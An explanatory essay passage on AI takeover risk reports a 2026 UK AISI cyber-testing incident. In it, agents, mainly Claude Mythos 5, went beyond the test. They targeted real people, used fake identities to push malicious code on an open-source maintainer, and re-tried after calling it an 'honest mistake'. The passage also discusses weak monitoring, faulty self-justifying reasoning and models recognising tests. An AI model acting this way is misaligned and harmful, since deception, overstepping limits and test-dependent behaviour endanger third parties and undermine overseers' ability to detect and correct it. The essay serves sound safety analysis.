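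These numbers will soon be out of date. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Rundown AI reports that METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration, but METR had no controlled experiment to test this. A later assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. One METR researcher made forecasts about AI programming in January 2026 and wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence a month later that the forecasts already felt much too conservative.

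AI research could still hit the same kind of bottleneck as laboratory science. As agents take over the easy tasks, researchers will spend more of their time on the tasks agents can't do, and experiments will compete for computing power. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes both as possible limits. Skeptics have a stronger argument when they cite these limits than when they cite a success rate of 46 percent.

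### An attack during a test

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested how well seven AI models could carry out cyberattacks. Each had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that staff left the internet connection on and switched off the developers' safeguards to see the most the models could do. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent went beyond the test and targeted real people or organizations, although nobody had told it to. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 such actions the institute identified. It took them in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

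In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project unrelated to the test. It created fake identities and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code. An outside developer examined the code and warned that it was malicious. Mythos 5 called this an "honest mistake," appeared to correct it and then tried to add the malicious code again, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Nobody approved the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

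AISI concluded that the agent was trying to finish the task it had been set, so this was not an attempted takeover. In some runs a mistake in the instructions had ruled out the intended solution, but agents also broke the rules when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. In titotal's table, Mythos 5 would count as a flawed tool rather than a failed conqueror.

Even so, it did several things that a takeover might require. It deceived strangers and kept going after people challenged it. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. Kokotajlo and Carlsmith both discuss AIs that help one another, and here agents did so without anyone arranging it. But they all had the same assignment, so they had no conflicting goals to overcome.

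The attack looks much like the failures that skeptics predict. Mythos 5 had not properly confirmed that the project was connected to its target, and its code looked suspicious as soon as somebody examined it. The attack also fits titotal's expectation that the first AIs to attack will be those that judge their chances poorly.

### How people noticed

The agents' unauthorized activity began on July 25. AISI discovered it on July 28, when its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff found the malicious code and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI had no system for watching the agents as they worked. Mythos 5 had used Tor to get around restrictions on a website, and a less conspicuous method might have gone unnoticed for longer.

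Investigators then learned the extent of what had happened by reading the records of all 122 runs. They would have no such records for an AI running on stolen computers. AISI also admits that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

Some earlier incidents took much longer to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic found three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but missed the fourth, from January 2026, until August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

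The wider search suggests that serious incidents have been uncommon. But to prevent a takeover, people must notice an attack while they can still stop it, and finding one seven months later might be too late. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the failure common to the 2026 incidents was a lack of monitoring. Poor monitoring is fairly easy to fix, so the slow detection may reflect careless testing more than the AI systems' skill at hiding.

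Reading an AI's reasoning might not reveal an attack either. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the July attack in a simulation and edited the summary Mythos 5 used to track its work. In one version they added 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs, although it usually answered correctly when the researchers asked separately whether this would harm a real person. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 runs.

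Mythos 5 often justified the attack by claiming that the maintainer was simulated. Its reasons were poor. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers think the model was probably reasoning toward whatever conclusion let it finish the task. They add that Anthropic's monitor would likely have missed one of the earlier incidents because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate. titotal counts on developers being able to inspect an AI throughout its development. Inspection would be less useful if an AI's account of its own actions were wrong in this way, even if the AI did not intend to deceive anyone.

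### What followed

AISI published its first report a week after discovering the attack. It told GitHub, the website that hosted the project, and contacted other people affected. It also began building systems to monitor tests as they run, and decided to make staff justify giving an agent internet access. According to Anthropic, open internet access was no longer standard in the institute's cyber tests by October. This is how titotal expects people to respond to a failure, by learning from it and making the next one harder.

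It is less clear that the AI systems became safer. Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios and measured how often each tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside its assignment:

| Developer | Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
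| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

Anthropic's models improved greatly after Mythos 5. The company suggests that better training may have helped, XenoSpectrum reports, but AISI can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognized the test. In 2 percent of runs, Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test of its behavior, and the newer Anthropic models raised the possibility much more often. This is a mild form of the problem MIRI describes, in which a dangerous AI looks harmless until it has a real chance to take over. Good behavior is weaker evidence of safety when a model recognizes the test, even though recognizing it doesn't prove bad intentions.

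Opus 5 and the newer Anthropic models mostly held back because they judged the attack harmful or outside their task. When Mythos 5 stopped, it was mainly because of practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account. A more capable model with Mythos 5's inclinations would overcome more of those obstacles.

UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model made such attacks more often than its predecessors in tests before its public release. The institute had switched off safeguards designed to block this activity. In 89 percent of runs, the model wrote in its reasoning that the results it was getting were fabricated, so it might have acted differently on the real internet. Greater capability doesn't always make this kind of behavior more common. In a separate analysis, UK AISI found that every model sometimes tried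 to cheat on cyber tests, but that more capable models didn't do so more often.

Risk proponents can point out that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than three months after the July attack, even though an official body had found that the model did similar things in simulations. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this, because they think warnings tend to change how people build AI without making them stop. But the July attack harmed nobody, so it is a weak test of how people would respond to a serious one, and titotal's forecast of a strong reaction was about an AI that deliberately killed people. In August, The Record described policymakers as rattled by AI companies' disclosures, which had raised questions about liability and about what companies should have to reveal.
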